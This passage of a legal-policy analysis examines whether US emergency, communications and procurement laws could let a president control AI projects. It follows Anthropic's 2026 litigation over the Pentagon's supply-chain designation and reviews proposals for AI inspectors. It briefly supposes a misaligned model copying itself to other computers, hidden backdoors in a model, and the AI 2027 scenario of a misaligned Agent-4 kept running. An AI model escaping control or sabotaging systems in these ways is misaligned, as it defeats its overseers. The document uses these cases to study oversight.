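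The justices didn't decide whether decades-old trade deficits could be an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The government claimed that no court could review the president's judgment on that question, and the majority didn't need to rule on that claim. A president could therefore still declare an emergency over China's progress in AI, and companies he gave orders to would do better to contest the powers he used than the emergency itself.

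### Refunds and replacement tariffs

The government had collected about $133.5 billion from the tariffs by mid-December 2025. It might have to return $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers, according to *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Supreme Court gave no instructions about refunds. In March, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled that every importer who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, but the administration wants to refund only those who sued.

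By August, importers had received more than $115 billion in refunds. Thousands of others, many of them small businesses, were still waiting because of technical errors or missing paperwork. Eaton's court certified a class action for them on October 8, and the government has until December 9 to respond to their request for automatic payment.

Refunds are a better remedy than most of the detainees or surveillance targets in earlier cases received, but they don't reach everyone the tariffs hurt. Shoppers who paid higher prices benefit only if the importers share the money.

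On the day of the ruling, Trump ordered a replacement tariff of 10 percent on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which addresses balance-of-payments problems. That tariff expired in July, and the administration then imposed new tariffs on 60 trading partners that it accused of doing too little about forced labor, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump administration just handed out $100,000,000,000 in 'Liberation Day' tariff refunds*, which drew on BBC reporting. Kavanaugh had predicted such replacements in his dissent, listing five other statutes that might support most of the same tariffs.

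Still, the ruling stopped Trump from raising the tariff on a country's goods by 50 points in a week at will. Section 122 caps a tariff at 15 percent and 150 days, after which only Congress can extend it, and most of the other statutes require an investigation first. But he kept much of his trade policy, and importers who objected to the new tariffs had to start again with different legal arguments.

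Trump also kept the emergencies in place after the ruling. He dropped tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but maintained the underlying emergency, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

### What Congress did

On April 2, 2025, the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. A resolution against the global tariffs failed on a 49–49 tie later that month. In late October, the Senate passed three resolutions against the emergencies behind the tariffs on Brazil, on Canada and on nearly all countries, each with between 50 and 52 votes in favor.

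The House didn't vote on any of them. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution and then requires a prompt vote, so a minority can normally force a vote. Republican leaders avoided this through a rule the House adopted on March 11, under which no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the February emergency. The House did much the same for the April emergency and later extended the freeze through January 2026.

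On February 10, 2026, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension, 217 to 214. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, 68 votes short of the number needed to override a veto. The Senate hadn't taken up the resolution when the Supreme Court ruled nine days later.

Gorsuch argued that this weakness is a reason to read emergency laws narrowly. If a court interprets a doubtful statute as granting a power, he wrote, Congress may find the power "almost impossible" to retrieve, because presidents will veto any attempt. Kavanaugh answered that Congress can still refuse to fund the government until it gets its way. This sometimes works, as with the Guantánamo transfers, but it is less effective against tariffs, which bring in money.

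Reformers in both parties have proposed ending every emergency after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it. Under that rule, either chamber could end a president's use of emergency powers for an AI project by refusing to extend the emergency. The president would still have any power that doesn't depend on a declared emergency, including the power to give companies orders under the Defense Production Act.

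### Could IEEPA reach data centers and models?

IEEPA covers only property in which a foreigner has "any interest." It probably doesn't cover a data center that an American company owns outright, pays for with American money and uses only for its own research. But many large AI projects have foreign investors or customers, and courts have interpreted "any interest" broadly. In 2002 an appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners were supposed to benefit from them.

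Presidents have already used the law to regulate AI. President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. In January 2024 his Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models, but it didn't finish the rules before he left office.

On August 26, 2026, six months after losing the tariff case, Trump declared an IEEPA emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electrical grid. Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* explains that the order cites the growing power needs of data centers and AI. The order lets the Energy Department block or undo purchases of equipment that it links to certain foreign entities and considers dangerous, and require utilities to isolate or remove equipment already installed. Because data centers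 need power, officials could use the order to delay a project without giving its owner any orders about AI. But the department would have to find a risk in the equipment itself and consider whether the grid would stay reliable.

In November 2026 Trump said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, and threatened those that did with a "huge tax". He gave few details and said that even cabinet members were hearing the idea for the first time, according to 444's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the BBC's. Under the tariff ruling, IEEPA doesn't let a president tax anything. An outright ban would have a better chance in court, because building in another country usually involves foreign land, contractors or partners.

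IEEPA would offer little support for the plan in AI 2027 to give five companies' data centers to OpenBrain. The law lets a president freeze property, but he can confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from the foreigners involved. An American rival might be unable to serve its foreign customers or spend its foreign investors' money, but it would still own its computers.

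AI models raise a different problem for the government, because IEEPA doesn't allow a president to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because users share such material on it. A developer that publishes its model's files could argue that they are informational too. The government would answer that a model is a working tool, and that the exemption doesn't cover some information subject to export controls. No court seems to have decided this question.

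### Section 606

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president much more direct control than IEEPA does, and it doesn't require a foreign interest. It lets a president close communications facilities or put them under the control of a government department, as long as the government pays the owners. For radio stations, any declared national emergency is enough. For wire communications, which would include most of the internet's cables, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

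Whether it applies to a data center depends on the Act's definition of wire communication, which includes the facilities and services "incidental to" sending messages by wire. A data center that delivers email or video arguably fits, but one that trains a model is harder to include because its chips mostly exchange numbers with one another inside the building. If a judge accepted that exchange as wire communication, nearly every computer in the country would qualify.

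Section 606 also puts a seized facility under a government department, which makes it a poor way to give computers to OpenBrain. It would be more useful for cutting off a data center. A president who feared that a misaligned model was copying itself to other computers could order the data center's network connections closed, and probably wouldn't need to show that training counts as communication. But he would need a plausible threat of war, and an AI built by an American company might not qualify.

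### What the tariff ruling means for AI

Companies resisting a broad use of IEEPA or Section 606 would often cite Roberts's opinion. No president has used either statute to take control of American computing, and the Supreme Court treated a similar lack of precedent as a sign that IEEPA didn't allow tariffs. The majority also emphasized that IEEPA's verbs are about sanctioning foreigners and controlling Americans' business with them, which doesn't describe a domestic research project.

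The ruling is weaker protection than the 6–3 vote suggests. It depended heavily on Congress's exclusive power to tax, and the government conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. A president dealing with military AI could claim some authority as commander in chief. Even Gorsuch accepted that the major questions doctrine might have less force in such a case. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would apparently not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters plus Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson. A company challenging the president would need to persuade those last three with arguments about the ordinary meaning of the statute.

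The stays would probably matter more than the doctrine. Appeals judges could leave the tariffs in force knowing that the government could repay the money. If they did the same for an order to share computing power, the recipient could spend 268 days training models, and no later ruling could undo that training. The owners' lawyers would have to explain this at the first hearing.

Even a quick court victory might not last. In the tariff case, the administration had a replacement order ready within hours. An administration that lost under IEEPA could likewise turn to the Defense Production Act or the Selective Service Act, and the companies would need another judge to stop it. Section 122 allowed the replacement tariff to last 150 days, which is longer than the three months Congress has in AI 2027.

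## Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026

In 2026 the government used national-security law against Anthropic, an American AI company, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Anthropic sued, and by the end of September one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon. During the same dispute, the White House reportedly influenced who could use Anthropic's Mythos model just by asking, which left the courts almost nothing to rule on.

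### The ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

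In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems) and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production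 Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A judge later pointed out that a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. He agreed that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

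### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Under that order, a military shipbuilder could not have used Claude even for its payroll. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's cited a statute.

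Agencies began complying within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week.

Hegseth made formal determinations afterward, on March 3, under two procurement laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of its most sensitive computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is available to executive agencies generally. The government had never before publicly designated an American company a supply-chain risk under such laws, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and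 told contractors not to use them in defense work.

Hegseth relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael dated it March 2, three days after the announcements it was meant to justify. He warned that a "hostile" Anthropic could hide backdoors in Claude or disable it during combat. He also complained that Anthropic had used the press against the department and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

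### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One was the federal appeals court in Washington, where the 2018 law lets a company challenge an exclusion notice within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The other was a federal trial court in San Francisco, where Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two social-media orders. It could easily show an injury because customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

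Section 3252 contains a clause that might have kept the designation made under it out of court. If the Pentagon limits what it discloses about a decision, no federal court may review an action taken "under such authority". An analysis in Lawfare found several ways around the clause, one being that it may cover only the choice to withhold information. Hegseth had announced his decision publicly, which probably made it harder for the government to rely on secrecy. The clause could be a much greater obstacle to court review if the Pentagon quietly excluded an AI company and classified its reasons.

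On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, 27 days after the posts. According to a passage quoted by WFMD, the injunction restored the situation as of the morning of February 27 but still allowed the government to take any lawful action it could have taken then.

The Washington court refused Anthropic's request for similar protection on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. That framing made it hard for the company to win. A judge asked to pause a national AI project in wartime would probably hear the same comparison, unless the plaintiffs could show harm beyond their own finances.

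Lin's injunction therefore didn't bring Claude back into the Pentagon, because the designation under the 2018 law still excluded it. Trump had to find another statute after he lost the tariff case, but Hegseth had invoked two from the start, so Anthropic had to win both cases to get what it wanted.

The Washington court hurried, hearing arguments on May 19, ten weeks after Anthropic filed. But the judges then asked for more briefs, and on June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, which led Anthropic to file a second petition as a precaution, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The ruling came on September 25, 206 days after Hegseth's determination, compared with 55 days in the steel case. The 180-day period for removing Claude had already ended.

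### The ruling for Anthropic

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found that officials' behavior contradicted the danger they described. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential under the Defense Production Act. Michael had kept negotiating after calling the company hostile. In April, senior White House officials had talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would deal with a suspected saboteur in these ways.

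She also examined whether Anthropic could do what Michael feared. The company submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government didn't rebut this. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Government lawyers eventually backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They argued instead that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been hostile in the press.

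That argument helped Anthropic prove retaliation. The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing a company for criticizing it, and Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She ruled that they had also violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond before they acted. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors under Section 3252, which requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Neither Michael's memo nor Hegseth's letters to congressional committees described any less intrusive measure the department had considered.

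Lin set aside the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. Her ruling therefore protects a company that criticizes the government, but does little to limit what a president may do to one that hasn't criticized it. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

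### The ruling for the Pentagon

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-judge majority. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt that it did so "with noble intentions", according to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but he held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives.

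His security argument, which doesn't depend on a backdoor, is that Anthropic could enforce its contract by training Claude to refuse, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He noted that Claude had refused requests from government users and that Anthropic had questioned whether its contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState, drawing on media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

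The worry is reasonable in general, because a model that refuses at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, and tests before deployment might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. But the two events are weak evidence for it. The refusals that Lin examined occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national-security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The question about the overseas operation came from an unnamed executive talking to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

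The majority didn't require strong evidence, though. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it read unclear parts of the law in the government's favor because national security was involved, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

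Henderson probably has the better reading of the word "manipulate". It comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general word in such a list by the words around it. The majority's reading could also cover every leading AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show a significant risk to national security, but a court that defers this much may not require much proof.

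### Why the answers differed

Hegseth used two statutes, and the decisions about them can both be right if Congress gave the Pentagon a narrower power in one than in the other. Section 3252 covers only the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system, and Lin found that an American company negotiating openly over a contract was not an adversary. The 2018 law applies to anyone, and Katsas accepted that it was broader.

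The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed the president's post and Hegseth's order that military contractors drop Anthropic entirely. Neither of the two statutes authorizes anything that broad. The judges in Washington reviewed only a decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors may use in defense work, which looks much more like an ordinary choice of supplier.

The courts' conclusions about Hegseth's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that he excluded it for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth signed both designations at about the same time, after the same quarrel with Anthropic. He may have had both motives, in which case the result depends on how much proof of danger a court demands before it looks at the angry posts. Lin checked the government's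 claims against the evidence, and the majority in Washington mostly asked whether a reasonable secretary could have believed them.

The courts also treated the lack of warning differently. Katsas thought it was enough that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterward. Lin saw no urgency that justified acting without warning, since the parties had been negotiating for months and the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

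### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's procedures for notice and response, that the ruling contradicted the court's earlier decisions on fair process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation.

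Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration opposed rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court.

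The request for rehearing was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force. Even if the judges agree to rehear the case, they may take many months, as the Fifth Circuit did in its Alien Enemies Act case.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government has a serious democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Congress can ban autonomous weapons or limit surveillance, and the government argues that if Congress hasn't done so, a supplier shouldn't impose its own restrictions through a contract. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the president and the Pentagon should control the military, "not a tech company", as Newsmax reported. Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company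 may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool and then reserving control over lawful uses of it.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them if it needed an exception. A commander can't run an operation that way, particularly if every supplier has different rules.

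But the Pentagon could avoid the problem by buying from someone else. OpenAI, xAI and Google all agreed to the terms that Anthropic refused, so the military could still get an AI model to use for any lawful purpose. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The argument about elected officials supports ending Anthropic's contract, but not making a shipbuilder stop using Claude.

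The promise to use AI only lawfully also depends on who interprets the law. A company that agreed to "all lawful uses" in 2002 would in effect have agreed to the NSA's warrantless surveillance, which government lawyers had secretly declared legal. Limits set by a supplier might have slowed that program.

In a national AI project, a developer that refused to continue might be one of the few outsiders who knew enough to object. The Anthropic dispute suggests that refusing would let the company act on its conscience but do less to protect the public, because officials could exclude it and continue with its rivals. In the AI 2027 scenario, the government would still have several developers to choose from.

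### The request about Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's help. On April 7, after briefing senior officials, the company announced Project Glasswing, which would use its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in software. News reports soon indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were using the model.

Then the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

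No statute gave the White House authority to block the release, and officials had published no standard for when a model was too dangerous to sell. Transformer points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. But the company had good reasons to avoid another dispute, because the president had threatened it with criminal consequences two months earlier and it was fighting the government in two courts.

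Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, the law defines who needs permission, what applicants must prove, which agency decides and how applicants can appeal. The White House had no such rules for deciding who could get Mythos. A company couldn't know in advance which models would need approval, or whether the next president would use the same criteria.

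Ball doesn't necessarily object to the decision itself. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone how to release models with such abilities, but he calls the intervention "extremely sub-optimal". The request's one clear advantage was speed. If Mythos was as dangerous as officials feared, they may have limited its spread in days, while Congress would have needed months to pass a law. A court case over a formal ban could have taken as long as the one over the designation.

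### Why a request is hard to challenge

In Anthropic's lawsuits, judges could check Hegseth's signed determinations against the conditions in the statutes, and the Pentagon had to produce the documents behind its decision. A White House request comes with no signed determination, statutory conditions or duty to produce documents. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies, covers final decisions that have legal consequences, and the president doesn't count as an agency. A government lawyer can also argue that nobody was obliged to comply with a request.

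The company that receives the request is the obvious plaintiff, but it has usually either complied, in which case the government will call its choice voluntary, or refused without being punished. A customer who wanted Mythos would have even more trouble, since they would need to prove that Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House, and Anthropic had already restricted access for its own reasons. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a similar claim by people who said that officials had pressured social-media companies to remove their posts, because they couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals.

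Courts sometimes treat a government request as an order. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors polite notices listing titles it considered objectionable. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed titles. In 2024 the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it.

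Anthropic might have had an unusually good case of this kind, because Trump and Hegseth made their threats in public. But both precedents involve the suppression of speech, and it isn't clear that selling access to a model is speech. Anthropic was also trying to repair its relationship with the White House, and in court it would have had to argue that it should be free to distribute a powerful hacking tool more widely.

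An executive order of June 2026 on evaluating AI models kept this voluntary approach. Companies can decline to take part, so they have less to sue over than they did under President Biden's reporting requirement, which imposed a specific legal duty. Still, the order was published, so Congress and the press can read it, while the request about Mythos became public only through a newspaper.

Officials could use the same method to speed up AI development. They could ask a company to skip a test, share a model with a military contractor or keep a worrying result from Congress, and hint that its export licenses or government contracts depended on its answer. A company as eager to please officials as OpenBrain is in AI 2027 would seldom insist on a written demand, so its employees might be the only people outside the government who knew about the request.

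## The inspectors general dismissed in 2025 and the AI inspectors proposed in 2026

If the White House informally asked an AI company to skip a safety test, an inspector general would be one of the few officials able to demand the records. On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. A judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate any of them.

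### Dismissal without notice

A president may remove the inspectors he appoints for any reason, but he must send both chambers of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Before Congress tightened this rule in 2022, at least one court had accepted a president's written statement that he had lost confidence in the inspector, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General*. The 2022 changes also make it harder to evade the waiting period by putting an inspector on leave. The president must give Congress 15 days' notice of the leave or make a specific finding that justifies acting sooner.

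An inspector who knows about a serious problem can still report it during those 30 days. Trump did not give the inspectors that time. The White House personnel office sent a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Eight of the 17 sued on February 12, including the inspectors for the Defense and State Departments. Judge Ana Reyes turned down their request for emergency relief two days later, held a hearing in March and ruled on September 24. She called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). But an injunction requires irreparable harm, and she didn't think losing 30 days in office qualified.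 If she reinstated the inspectors, Trump could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again a month later, and they might spend that month on leave.

This reasoning makes sense if the harm is a lost month of work, which back pay can fairly remedy. But the notice rule exists largely to warn Congress, which wasn't a party to the case, although a group of senators filed a brief. If an inspector were about to report a dangerous AI model, those 30 days could matter a great deal, and back pay would not help the people who never got the report.

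The inspectors hadn't appealed by late July 2026, when Reyes was scheduling the next stage of the case. She hasn't yet decided their claim for back pay or the government's argument that the notice rule unconstitutionally limits the president's power to dismiss officials.

Meanwhile the Senate was confirming replacements. The new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Trump also replaced three acting inspectors general, which the law allows if the substitute already works in an inspector general's office. One of the three, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counts more removals of inspectors general under Trump than under all other presidents combined.

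### When a department head can stop an inspection

A president may be able to keep an inspector away from a secret project without firing anyone. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the defense secretary's control for any audit or investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can stop the inspector from starting or finishing such an audit or investigation, seeing the information, or issuing a subpoena if the secretary decides that national security requires it.

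If the secretary stops an investigation, the inspector must send several congressional committees a statement within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to give his reasons. An investigation of an AI project could therefore stop for two months before Congress learned why, which is longer than AI 2027 leaves between the oversight committee's vote on Agent-4 and the arrival of Agent-5.

Similar clauses cover the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. They have a reasonable purpose, since an audit could expose a military operation. But a defense secretary could plausibly apply the Pentagon's clause to almost everything in a national AI project, including the results of safety tests.

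The Energy Department's clause is narrower. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, the energy secretary can keep the inspector general from seeing Restricted Data, information on safeguarding nuclear material, and intelligence. Research on training AI models isn't Restricted Data, so to withhold it the secretary would probably have to classify it as intelligence. If Congress wanted a project to stay open to inspection, it might do better to put the project in the Energy Department than in the Pentagon.

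An inspector general can also be denied access without a formal order, as when the NSA's inspector general asked for the legal opinions behind the surveillance program and didn't get them.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by putting them on a commission whose members he could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, worked this way. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct or neglect. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

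Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President, whom voters can hold responsible. Officials who use that power on the President's behalf must answer to him, so he must be able to fire them at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same protection from removal for the same commission.

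Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution doesn't say who may remove officials, apart from impeachment, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the Court upheld the removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, and an AI regulator would have no comparable history.

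The decision leaves Congress to choose between giving AI inspectors more power and protecting them from dismissal. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for example by writing binding rules or suing. An official who could order a company to stop a training run would clearly be exercising that power, so the president could dismiss that official at any time. An inspector who only examined models and published the results might not be, and Congress might still be able to protect that inspector's job.

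Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* considers moving inspectors general into the legislative branch, where the president couldn't fire them. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so inspectors there could only investigate and report, not halt anything.

Lower-ranking inspectors might have more job security. *Slaughter* didn't settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head or another senior official, from being fired. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that Congress can, in the case of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had fired without giving a reason. He awarded her back pay, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. By the time of the ruling, about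 15 months after she was fired, she had taken another job.

The board that hears federal employees' appeals had reached the opposite conclusion in March, ruling against two fired immigration judges. A federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges hear their case, and a law professor quoted in CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* expects it to reach the Supreme Court. If the immigration judges win, an engineer the Commerce Department stationed inside an AI company could have more job security than the head of the agency.

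Congress also has indirect tools, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require Senate confirmation, set a commission's quorum, or require the commission to act by supermajority vote. On a commission split almost evenly between the parties, a supermajority rule would require at least one member from outside the president's party to agree. Such rules slow an agency down, which is a serious drawback if its job is to stop a dangerous model quickly.

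### Five proposals for inspecting AI companies

The executive branch can already stop an AI model in practice. On June 12, 2026, the government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic responded by turning both off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the models returned the next day. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*.

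The proposals of late 2026 would give such decisions a clearer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones from members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

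Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. In November, Dario Amodei outlined a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would inspect | Who could probably remove them | What the government could stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluators overseen by Commerce; a June draft from the same sponsors used licensed private auditors | For private auditors, the company or the licensing agency | Deployment of dangerous models | The government |
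| MONITOR Act | Evaluators overseen by Commerce | The president, through Commerce | Release of an advanced model without approval | The government |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce, within civil-service law | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set pace | The government |
| Anthropic's bill | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | The company that pays them | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
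| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Whoever employs them | Risky training | The government |

All five give the power to start a shutdown to the executive branch. That would help against a reckless company, if the president wanted to restrain it. In AI 2027, though, government officials sit on the committee that keeps Agent-4 running. A Commerce Department official who tried to overrule the committee would work for the same president, who could quickly dismiss them.

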